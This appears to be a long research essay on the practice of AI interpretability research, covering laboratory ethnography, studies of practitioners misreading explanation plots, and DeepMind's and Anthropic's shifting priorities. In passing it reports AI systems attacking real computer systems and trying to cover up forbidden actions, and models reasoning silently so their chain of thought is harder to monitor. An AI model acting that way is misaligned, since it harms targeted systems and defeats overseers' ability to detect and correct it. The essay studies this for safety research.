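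The best time for an ethnographer to observe a team would be when two of its tools disagree. If a probe finds a concept at some layer but patching shows no effect there, the team might plausibly try both tools on a model whose workings it knows, or side with the tool its own members built.

### Unexpected results in lab meetings

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied how scientists reason when they get results they didn't expect. According to *How real science labs work* (2014), a summary of one of his papers, he followed four molecular biology laboratories for a year, reading drafts and sitting in on meetings. Times Higher Education reports that he analysed laboratory conversations over six years and that more than half of the experiments discussed in his recordings gave unexpected results.

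Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes a magazine article that puts the figure above 75% in some laboratories. Jonah Lehrer, who wrote the article, admitted in 2012 to making up quotations in one of his books, so the higher figure may be unreliable.

When a result surprised them, the scientists usually blamed the method first, suspecting the wrong amount of a chemical or faulty equipment. This is a sensible first guess in a field where techniques often fail, and it takes less work to check than a new theory. They took the surprise more seriously when it recurred in further experiments. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that there is a large myth about accidental discovery, and he rejected the idea that one revolutionary result makes scientists revise their thinking.

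Colleagues helped because they weren't attached to the original explanation. In meetings they suggested other causes and asked for controls. Gemba Academy, a management training company, quotes a report that their questions made scientists reconsider data they had ignored. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure*, which summarises Lehrer's article, adds that laboratories whose members all came from one field were much less efficient at solving such puzzles. The year-long study covered only four laboratories, so some other difference between them could easily explain that result.

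An interpretability experiment may take minutes, while a biological one takes weeks. This difference could change the pattern. A researcher who gets a strange result can fix a suspected bug and rerun the test twenty times before the next meeting. Colleagues would then see only the last run, and their questions would come too late to recover anything useful from the earlier ones.

This is speculation, but an observer could easily check it by recording each surprise when it happens, the first explanation offered, and whether anyone outside the project heard about it. The observer would also need to note how often "there must be a bug" turned out to be true, since in software it often is.

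### The world's resistance

Much of Latour and Woolgar's book concerns TRF, a hormone whose chemical structure was in dispute in January 1968. By January 1970, scientists regarded the structure as a discovery about nature. Latour and Woolgar argue that reality can't explain this change, because the structure counted as real only once the dispute was over. They define reality as the set of statements that people consider too difficult to modify.

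Critics object that this ignores how the world limits which claims hold up. Someone who believes in a false structure will sooner or later get results that don't fit it, however persuasively they argue. Havstad notes that the philosopher Ian Hacking accepted the book's account of how scientists earn and use credibility but rejected its apparent implication that facts aren't real. Jonas Salk, who founded the institute, wrote a friendly introduction to the book but said there that many details of his own work did not fit its picture.

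Latour and Woolgar reply that they don't deny facts or reality. They argue that scientists don't have the answer until a dispute is settled, so an observer shouldn't use it to explain why one side won. They add that a fact works outside the laboratory only where people have rebuilt some of the laboratory's conditions. For example, a hospital can check whether the hormone somatostatin lowers a patient's growth hormone only if it has the right assay.

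The reply gives observers a good rule, because it stops them from assuming that the eventual winners reasoned better all along. But it doesn't fully explain how disputes end. Latour and Woolgar say that scientists accepted the structure of TRF partly because the evidence came from a mass spectrometer, and disputing its output meant disputing a large part of physics. If the evidence had come from a cruder technique, chemists would have objected. This explains why nobody challenged the spectrum, but not why it had those particular lines.

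Dunbar's recordings support the same conclusion, since scientists with elaborate theories and strong reasons to want them confirmed kept getting results that didn't confirm them. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, takes a middle position in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). He describes research as alternating between resistance, when the material doesn't behave as scientists intended, and accommodation, when they change the apparatus, the plan or the theory in response.

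For interpretability, this suggests keeping one record of the model's outputs and another of the team's arguments about them. A patched activation either turns *Rome* into *Paris* or it doesn't, and persuasion can't alter the output. But the team can argue at length about whether the change shows where the model stores a fact, where it recognises a landmark, or only that the patch disrupted something. An observer needs the first record to capture the resistance and the second to capture most of the interpretation.

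### Inside AI laboratories

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in AI laboratories in the 1980s, among people who built expert systems. These programs imitated a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying rules the builders had drawn from interviews. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe found that the builders treated knowledge as something to extract from the expert's head and put into the machine. They tended to leave out whatever the expert did by habit or picked up from colleagues.

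The people Forsythe observed also described their own jobs narrowly. When asked about their work, they talked about designing systems and writing code, and barely counted the meetings, messages and administration that she saw taking up much of their day. Interpretability researchers may leave out similar work. One might report having "run some patching experiments" and forget the hour she spent choosing prompts with a colleague, even though that choice may have determined the result. Comparing a researcher's own account of a day with an observer's notes would reveal such omissions.

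Florian Jaton studied a laboratory that developed image-processing algorithms and published the results as *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). According to Engdahl's summary in *Pixels and Weights* (2025), the core of the work was making "ground truths", the datasets of correct answers against which researchers train and test a model. One group Jaton followed wanted an algorithm to find the parts of a picture that draw the eye. Before any algorithm could be right or wrong about this, the group had to choose pictures, decide what would count as an answer, and get people to mark the pictures.

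The sociologist Isak Engdahl saw something similar when he spent 14 months following a consortium building a dataset of first-person video. The dataset was meant to capture unscripted daily life "in the wild", but coordinating the people who wore the cameras affected what they recorded.

The labelled examples used to train a probe are also a ground truth. Researchers compiling true and false statements about cities might discard "Jerusalem is in Israel" as too contentious. If Jaton's findings carry over, such decisions help define what the researchers later call the model's representation of truth. An observer would want to be present when they discard examples, because the published dataset won't contain them.

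Engdahl's study, based on a month in a leading academic computer vision laboratory in North America, is the closest of these studies to interpretability. He describes how the researchers coped with not being able to see directly why their models behaved as they did. He calls one part of their job "pipeline welding", or joining components so that each one's output can serve as the next one's input.

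To predict how people dance, for example, the researchers collected online videos of couples. They used software to estimate each dancer's position in three dimensions, converted the movements into a vocabulary of numbered pieces, and trained a model to predict the next piece. One researcher called the three-dimensional data a "pseudo ground truth" because it was an estimate.

Interpretability researchers also build on estimates, such as an SAE's features, the names a language model may suggest for those features, and the links in an attribution graph. Researchers plausibly check the estimates they produced themselves and trust the ones they downloaded. An observer could test this by asking who last checked each estimate, and how.

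Engdahl uses the term "awareness contexts" for the settings, from dashboards to meetings, in which researchers work out what a model is doing. At one meeting, an animated body moved in a strange S shape. A colleague asked whether the shape came from the training data or whether the model had learned to generate it. The presenter said he had written it himself and hadn't checked whether it was in the training data. If the colleague hadn't asked, the group could have gone on explaining a movement that the model had never produced.

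The researchers mostly wanted to understand a model well enough to take the next step. One said that some experiments help you understand the behaviour of the black box, "but not necessarily why it works". Engdahl contrasts this with interpretability, where researchers try to trace causes. Interpretability researchers may still settle for practical understanding more often than their papers suggest. One sign would be a researcher saying "the model uses this feature to recall the city" after looking at a plot but before intervening on the model.

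When the vision researchers judged each other's solutions, they called a clever way to get something working a "trick" and a quick fix that they thought less of a "hack". In one discussion, some of them considered a component a hack and others considered it a trick, and the group set it aside for methods that it trusted to produce results in time.

Many tricks were never described in the body of a paper. Lowering the learning rate for large scenes, for example, was mentioned in the notes that accompany a piece of code. One person described learning the field as trying to download everyone else's tricks into your brain, which recalls the laser builders who couldn't work from written instructions.

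Interpretability researchers presumably have their own tricks, such as knowing which layers to skip or how strongly to steer. A list of them would help newcomers. It might also reveal problems, because a trick that makes features easier to read could make them look more meaningful than they are.

Automation may change who knows how to make an experiment work. In the Data & Society panel discussion *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), Nicole Nelson, who studies scientific methods at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that biologists commonly ask whether a student can make a technique work "in their hands". In an automated laboratory, scientists can no longer base their trust in a result on who produced it. They have to judge the data by its own properties, which takes different skills. On the same panel, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri warned that scientists who work with AI may produce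 more and understand less, while feeling more confident.

Interpretability teams that delegate experiments to coding agents could face this problem early, because an agent may pick the layer, discard noisy prompts and adjust the steering strength without being taught to and without anyone noticing.

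## Field studies of practitioners using interpretability tools

Several researchers, mostly in human-computer interaction, have studied people who use interpretability tools at work. Most of the people studied are data scientists at companies. The best-known studies date from 2020, and many of the models involved made predictions from tables of personal or financial records. The tools of that time were simpler than SAEs or attribution graphs. Most of them score how much each part of the input, such as a person's age or a word in a sentence, contributed to the output, which practitioners call feature attribution. By "feature" they mean part of the input, whereas interpretability researchers usually mean a pattern in the activations.

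### A notebook with planted faults

The most detailed observations come from Kaur, Nori and colleagues in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They interviewed six data scientists about problems that come up in everyday work, built those problems into an exercise, and watched eleven people at a large technology company do it.

Each participant received a notebook (a document that combines code, results and notes) with a dataset, a trained model and an interpretability tool already set up. The data described people in the United States in 1994, and the model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 from attributes such as age, education and occupation. Participants explored the material on their own and then answered ten questions, six of which were about the built-in problems.

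Six of the eleven worked with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each variable:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(weekly hours) + …

Each f is a curve that the user can plot, so the plots show what the model computes. The other five had a more complicated model and SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the variables. Suppose a model gives the average person a 25% chance of a high income. Knowing one man's education raises this to 45%, knowing only his age raises it to 35%, and knowing both raises it to 65%. Education adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after age, so SHAP credits it with the average, 25, and by the same method credits age with 15. Together they account for the 40 points between this man's prediction and the average person's. With more variables, SHAP averages over every possible order.

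| Problem | What Kaur and colleagues did | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant variables | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
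| Old data | Asked whether the model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants caught only 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing counted as noticing. They did well on the last two, which they could answer without spotting anything odd in a plot. They noticed the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

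The false ages produced a visible spike at 38. One participant, who was using the additive model, said the plot clearly showed the spike, wasn't sure why it was there, and decided that it made sense. The plot correctly showed that the model had learned to favour 38-year-olds, so a more faithful tool would not have helped. Another participant ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result for age matched SHAP's, declared "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. But the test used the same altered data, so its result was almost certain to match.

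Participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several trusted the tools because they were public and popular, and one reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right". Two participants were skeptical, including one who couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and wondered whether it was an interpretability tool at all.

### Explanations with the names swapped

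Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. About half saw the tools' real output. The rest saw output in which the researchers had rearranged the variable names so that the least important variables appeared most important.

Respondents who saw the swapped names were less confident in the model than the others, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. They seldom voiced suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. One of them wrote that it made "actual sense" that having a college education, a full-time private-sector job and a civilian spouse, and being white, indicated a high income. A respondent who saw the real explanations reasoned that widowed people probably earn more because they inherit assets.

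No more than 5.6% of respondents accurately described the score axis on any of the three types of plot. Roughly half didn't understand it at all, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. Respondents read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's.

These results are strong evidence that people misread the plots, but weaker evidence that the plots made people trust the model too much. Neither study included a group without a tool, and such a group might have missed even more of the faults. About two-thirds of the respondents leaned towards deployment, but the decision had no consequences for them, and one of them cited the model's performance figures, which is a sensible reason. The result with the swapped names is harder to explain away, because people sensed that something was wrong with the model, yet this made no detectable difference to what they would do with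 it.

Respondents with more machine learning experience read the plots slightly more accurately and were slightly less willing to deploy. However, experience accounted for only about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17). One respondent with four years' experience looked at swapped names and saw no red flags, while another who had worked in the field for two months worried about the spike in the late thirties.

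### Explanations between colleagues

Participants in these two studies worked alone, but in a company an explanation usually has to satisfy several people. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. They describe three roles. Builders develop the model, consumers use its results, and breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, know enough about the subject or the law to find fault with it. One person can have several roles.

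In these accounts, builders and breakers negotiate what counts as a good explanation, often starting before the model exists. In heavily regulated industries, some builders work with auditors early on to write a paper explaining every variable and why using it is legal. A data scientist in healthcare learned that a ranking of 200 variables was useless to doctors, who have about five things they always look at. The team needed several discussions to find out what the doctors could act on.

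A doctor may improve an explanation by noticing that a pattern makes no medical sense. Explanation can also become persuasion. A data scientist in finance said he gave internal auditors plots until they trusted his work, which allowed him more freedom in choosing models. A user-experience researcher was uneasy about how such trust spreads. He said that when everyone around them says the AI works, people build on it, and assumptions pile up on assumptions.

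Many of the builders had tried SHAP or LIME, and they were generally uneasy about both. LIME is an older method that changes the input slightly and measures the effect on the output. The data scientist in finance got very different results each time he ran it. SHAP was consistent, but he didn't think consistency alone made it good enough. Many builders also spent their time comparing successive versions of a model, and they had no standard method for doing this.

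Hong and colleagues chose interviews over observation to reach more companies, and they started with their own contacts. Their evidence is therefore self-report from people already interested in the subject. It shows what practitioners think interpretability is for. One practitioner said, "Interpretability is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model."

Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, in *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), also found a social side to the work of 18 practitioners who used text data at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with formulating a problem, investigating it together and working across teams that had no standard practices. The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates" who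 benefit from regular teaching as they work. The idea is plausible for any field whose methods keep changing, although the evidence for it comes from only seven people.

### How practitioners check what they see

People who develop language models often inspect them and their data without specialised tools. *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development* (Qian, Reif and Kahng, 2024) reports interviews with ten people at Google who examine the text that goes into or comes out of language models. All ten looked at this text in spreadsheets, usually a handful of examples at a time. "I'll read the first 10 examples, and then maybe some in the middle," one said. Several stressed that this was their own habit and that others probably used something more sophisticated.

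The model developers said they looked at training data only when the model's output surprised them, so bad data that led to the expected result would go unnoticed. Seven practitioners also wrote their own analysis code. Many ready-made tools fall between a spreadsheet and custom code, but the few people who used one each used something different. The toolmakers thought the field was too young to have settled on common tools, while the model developers said their needs were too specialised. But when Qian and colleagues asked about those needs, people gave similar answers. Six, for instance, wanted a summary of a dataset's main characteristics.

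Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 of the 94 people they had contacted for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). The interviewees tried to explain the decisions of models that process text, such as hate speech detectors. All of them used SHAP, LIME or both, and 11 considered their methods insufficient for their goals. They had no ground truth to check explanations against, because collections of correct explanations are expensive to make and usually don't exist. Some also lacked knowledge of the subject. For example, an engineer may see which words drove a decision about a medical text but be unable to tell whether those words should have driven it. The interviewees' usual methods also became impractical for large language models.

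Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, about two-thirds of them in academia. Nine used only models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34, who applied explanation methods to models they couldn't read. They described a recent project and could usually choose more than one answer.

Asked why they chose their method, 53% of respondents said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% said rigorous research supported it. To check their explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge and 35% used a clear quantitative measure. Nearly a quarter had not checked them, and most of this group assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Yet 76% said the method had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people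 who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

Only four of the 43 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the percentages mostly describe users of other methods. Feature attribution was the most common, used by 71% of the 34. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining AI models from three leading conferences, and found that only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, while 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about concept-based methods, which include SAEs. Field studies thus mostly cover tools that are no longer the main focus of research.

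### Tests of newer tools

Researchers have begun to test mechanistic tools with users, but mostly with beginners. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), Eidt and Feldhus tested a web application on 18 computer science undergraduates for about an hour each. One of its pages draws a graph of features in a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a second AI model names the features and summarizes the graph.

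The students answered multiple-choice questions about what they saw, and even the novices got 95% right. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the written explanations made up for a lack of experience. But when nearly everyone scores close to 100%, it's hard to tell from the scores who understands more. In interviews, students said the main circuit graph overwhelmed them, and they often relied on the facilitator for context. They preferred a view that showed a small part of the graph at a time.

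The application also checks its own summaries, and it approved 45 of 46 claims about the main graph. One approved claim was that the model's early layers break down the basic elements of the text, and the stated evidence was that this is a well-established general principle. So the checker can approve a claim about one prompt because it matches what people already believe about language models. Other checks were stricter, and removing the features in the graph changed the model's output much more than removing random ones.

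Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with the rival teaching tool, but the difference in test scores was too uncertain to show whether one taught people more or both taught equally well. PatchLens users reported less mental effort and tended to blame their difficulties on the interface rather than the material. In the earlier workshop with philosophy students, 10 of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the standard display for the logit lens. Several wanted to change the model's internals and see what happened, because the lens could only point to interesting behaviour.

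A few tests have involved people from the field. For *DECODE* (2026), three interpretability researchers, with one to three years' experience, each spent about two hours diagnosing faulty explanations of SAE features. They judged a selection of features by hand, and the software extended their judgements to the rest. The developers chose detailed case studies over a controlled experiment because the task requires so much specialist knowledge. For *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five doctoral students who knew SAEs tried a tool that lists features and the model's error rate on texts that activate them. Both teams were evaluating their own software, so participants worked in the way it allowed, on a task someone else had chosen.

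Open surveys of the field have drawn few respondents. For *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025), Davis asked machine learning researchers which tools they used and what frustrated them, and one published chart shows only two responses. Davis also interviewed Shivam Raval, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, who valued interactive visualizations for forming and testing hypotheses but worried that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools.

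### Which findings carry over to safety researchers

Interpretability researchers in AI safety should be less prone to some of these mistakes than the data scientists of 2020. The survey's worst results, on what the axes meant, probably don't apply to them, because someone who has written the code for a patching experiment knows what its vertical axis measures. Many safety researchers also know the mathematics well enough to derive the method themselves.

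This protection covers only the tools that researchers have built or studied closely. Many now download someone else's SAE or read its features on a website. Building a tool also no longer guarantees understanding it. Lin, Chanin and Hanna write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026) that an interpretability application often takes only "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". A researcher who gets a plotting tool this way may know as little about its scores as the participants knew about SHAP's. "Perpetual intermediates" probably describes safety researchers too. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders both date from 2026, so hardly anyone outside the teams that developed them can have used either for long.

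Safety researchers very likely also tend to choose convenient or popular methods, since most of the people who admitted to doing so in 2026 were academics. Safety researchers have deadlines too, and a well-documented library saves them weeks.

The bias towards deployment applies less well to safety researchers. Kaur and colleagues asked people whether a product was ready, and an odd spike in a plot is a nuisance to someone making that decision. A researcher who studies a model for its own sake may find the spike the most interesting thing in the plot. Moshkovitz and colleagues also exempt research aimed at scientific understanding from their main criticism. But safety researchers also examine models shortly before release, when their work informs a decision much like the one in the survey. Negotiation between roles should matter most here, because the people who trained the model, those who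 inspect it and those who decide on its release may all want different things from an explanation. In a small academic project, one person may build the tool, interpret its output and write the paper, with no breaker to look for faults until the paper reaches reviewers.

Safety researchers are less able than the data scientists to check an explanation against expert knowledge. A doctor knows things about disease that don't come from the model, but nobody has such independent knowledge of what a feature in the middle of a language model should represent. People know how they would work out which city the Colosseum is in, but the model may do it differently, so an explanation that matches human reasoning isn't necessarily right. The lack of ground truth that Dhaini's interviewees complained about is therefore at least as serious for safety researchers.

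Safety researchers, however, can intervene on the model, for example with activation patching, whereas the exercise with the income model didn't ask participants to change anything inside it. Being able to intervene is an advantage as long as the researcher runs the test and would accept an unwelcome result.

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety research is that people invent reasons for whatever a plot shows. Even people who understand the mathematics can do this. The participant who ran a statistical test was being careful, but the check failed because the test and the plot shared a flaw. The same thing could happen with a probe and a steering vector made from the same labelled statements. If the true statements were shorter than the false ones, both might capture length rather than truth, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Researchers may also invent explanations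 for the passages that activate an SAE feature, and reading the top ten is similar to reading the first ten rows of a spreadsheet.

A version of the survey with swapped names could test this on interpretability researchers. Half would receive a real attribution graph for the Colosseum sentence, and the other half the same graph with the labels of its strongest and weakest features exchanged. All participants would explain their graph and rate their confidence. If the two groups were equally confident, expertise would not have protected the second group from being misled by the labels. The experimenters could then let participants run interventions on the model and count how many in the second group discovered the swap.

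## Choosing the problem, the method and the hypothesis

Before analysing any results, someone has to choose which model to study, which behaviour to explain and which tool to use. Most evidence about these choices comes from researchers' own accounts. In the two fullest, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic announce a change of direction. This makes them unusually frank about their past choices, but they may also remember their old approach as worse than it was.

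### DeepMind's year of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable, which would simplify many other interpretability problems (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

To find out whether its SAEs were improving, the team relied on two scores. Sparsity is the number of features active at once, and a short list is easier to read than a long one. Reconstruction is how well those features can stand in for the original activation. A common way to measure it uses the model's loss, which is its error in predicting text:

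loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with the SAE's version) ÷ (loss with the activation removed − normal loss)

Suppose the model's loss is normally 2, rises to 7 when the activation is removed, and is 2.5 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The SAE has then recovered 4.5 of the 5 points, or 90%. A new design counted as progress if it recovered more with the same number of active features.

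The team found designs that did this but couldn't work out what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic, but it looked highly unrealistic. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what a researcher could do at 90% that was impossible at 85%. The error also included concepts, since larger SAEs picked up some that smaller ones had missed. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), given the day after the post came out. He called the metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

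The team learned more about SAEs when it tried to use them for practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle data unlike its training examples better than an ordinary probe would, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. In March 2025 the team published its negative results and made SAEs a lower priority. It still saw some use for them, but thought the field was investing too much in them.

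SAEs did help when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, working with the team through MATS, used SAEs to study why models make things up. They stumbled on features that seemed to track whether the model knew any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. But when researchers already had a concept in mind, they did better with labelled examples and a probe or steering vector. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial exception. SAEs made better detectors of personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

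This account is fairly credible because a team has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own year's work. The team's claim that it would have made much faster progress with practical tasks is harder to assess, because we can't observe what would have happened had it chosen them in 2024.

### Proxy tasks, simple methods and two-week limits

The December 2025 post turns this experience into a procedure. Its overall aim is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to go well. A project starts from a "North Star", a meaningful stepping stone towards that aim, such as detecting deception in future systems. Researchers can rarely study future systems directly, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that tracks the North Star. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researcher that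 they were closer to the real goal. The reconstruction scores failed this test because the team couldn't say which goal better scores would bring closer.

In his talk, Nanda described how the team narrows down its choice of projects. It starts with everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what seems essential. It then narrows these to what interpretability researchers can do better than others, and finally to what they can test on current models.

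One MATS project that the team supervised shows how a focused project works. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from flawed data. In their proxy task, every training example contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed, and switched datasets along the way, before they succeeded by removing the directions in the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept. Because the task stayed essentially the same throughout, they could tell when a method had failed.

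Exploratory projects start from curiosity. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, also MATS trainees, compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, especially those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. When the trainees supplied the "Wait", the base model was decent at backtracking too. They concluded that the base model could backtrack but failed to do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They formed the hypothesis before choosing the proxy task, which the procedure allows. Nanda and colleagues call their accounts of both projects "stylised", so the actual work was probably messier.

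The main safeguard for exploration is a time limit. The team aims for two weeks, pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, researchers should look for a proxy task that could validate their findings, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the limit once. The task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do, but the prediction should concern the model's behaviour. For example, showing that turning a feature up makes the model invent biographies is stronger evidence than saying that the feature represents familiar names.

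The choice of method follows a similar rule. Researchers should start with quick methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), probing or steering, and build something complicated only if those fail. The post admits that interpretability researchers, including those who wrote it, have a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. Its main example of using a simple method instead is Anthropic's suppression of a model's awareness of being tested with a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better on this task.

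A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such confessions but fail on a model that lies without writing this down. The post advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from the goal, but it doesn't specify when to do this or who should do it. That omission matters, since in 2024 DeepMind's team took months to see clearly that the numbers it was improving were the wrong ones.

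### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

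DeepMind's reasons included disappointment with the progress of reverse engineering, while Lindsey's have more to do with demand for interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, a natural question for interpretability. Alignment training also often generalises poorly, so efforts to shape Claude's character change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team would like to predict such failures.

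A third reason, which directly affects the choice of method, is that researchers will learn less from reading what models write if models do more of their thinking silently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

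This complicates DeepMind's advice. In 2025, its team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from chains of thought, and it put them among the first things to try. Researchers can still start with the simplest method, but the simplest one that works may increasingly be one that reads activations.

Both announcements describe priorities but don't record how staff spent their time. Anthropic's research has also remained more varied than a single announcement suggests. In June 2026, more than a year after DeepMind turned away from SAEs, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a new kind of SAE in *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders*, a note from Anthropic's Fellows program. In August, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still began *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* from the ambitious hope of reading a network like a computer program.

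### What narrows the choice

A lab's strategy leaves thousands of possible questions open. Researchers cut them down further, partly for reasons that have little to do with importance.

Behaviours that are easy to score have an advantage as case studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku will answer a two-option question correctly, but it often picks the wrong option if the user first hints at a harmful purpose. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call this a useful case study because one phrase triggers it, the answer is either right or wrong, and the change is obvious. On their 129 questions, the hint reduced accuracy from 100% to 48.1%. Turning down a single feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%.

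The researchers themselves describe the attraction of a clean metric, and the metric clearly helped them test their explanation. The effect of this attraction on the field as a whole is an inference. A model can also withhold information by being vague or by leaving one step out of a long answer. These behaviours are harder to score and may well get less attention for that reason.

The evidence on which models researchers use is better, because papers name the model they studied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that most recent work used weak models. Old models also remain in use. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (November 2026), nuppal replaced the parts of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with components related to the SAE.

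Cost and access only partly explain this. Turner and colleagues work at Anthropic and still trained their own one-layer model. They wanted one simple enough that they could examine individual connections and ask whether each helps the model or is a useless or harmful by-product of squeezing many concepts into little space. Nanda and colleagues are wary of such models because a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that no modern system shares. They don't rule these projects out, but they expect a more convincing case for them.

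Existing tools influence choices too. Goel and colleagues used features that other colleagues had extracted for an earlier project, and nuppal adapted a design from an earlier post. Neither reports choosing the tool before the question, which is the opportunism Knorr Cetina saw in Berkeley. Reuse is often sensible, and DeepMind's post recommends attribution graphs to anyone who already has the components for making them. But a researcher who starts with an SAE will tend to look for an explanation in terms of features, and may be slow to consider that the prompt was ambiguous.

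Mentors may plausibly influence which problems trainees choose, but this is largely undocumented. Several examples in DeepMind's post come from trainees' projects that closely fit the team's interests. Mentors may have proposed the questions, selected applicants who already shared their interests, or described the projects afterwards in their own terms. The original project proposals would help distinguish these possibilities, but programmes don't usually publish them.

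The most specific testimony about the pull of prominent people and fashions comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire and formerly at OpenAI, who helped to found the study of circuits. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, examined a network that recognises images. A feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons (single computing units) that otherwise responded to dogs. They took this as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If networks work this way, researchers who interpret single neurons will be misled, and they need something like an SAE to separate the concepts first.

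In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata now says they misread the circuit. It was the only example they showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper he co-wrote, adds that much of the field moved towards learned features because it believed neurons were hopelessly complex.

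If this history is right, one striking example from two respected researchers influenced years of work. But this account comes from people promoting an alternative, and researchers had other grounds for believing in superposition, which Turner and colleagues still took as their starting point in August 2026. The fashion is well documented, but whether it rested on an error is disputed.

Cammarata's essay then attracted a great deal of attention. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. This attention could easily draw researchers towards neurons, but there is no evidence yet that it has. Anthropic Fellows published a study of neurons in November, a little over a month after the essay, but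 they had probably begun work before the essay came out.

### The dispute over curiosity and usefulness

Some critics of DeepMind's post thought the field had been too ambitious, and others thought it was no longer ambitious enough.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and left it out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Commenting on the post, he thanked Nanda for changing course publicly, since most people do it quietly, but he thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed the long dominance of one approach partly on a "genius worship culture" in the safety community, which he said centered on Olah.

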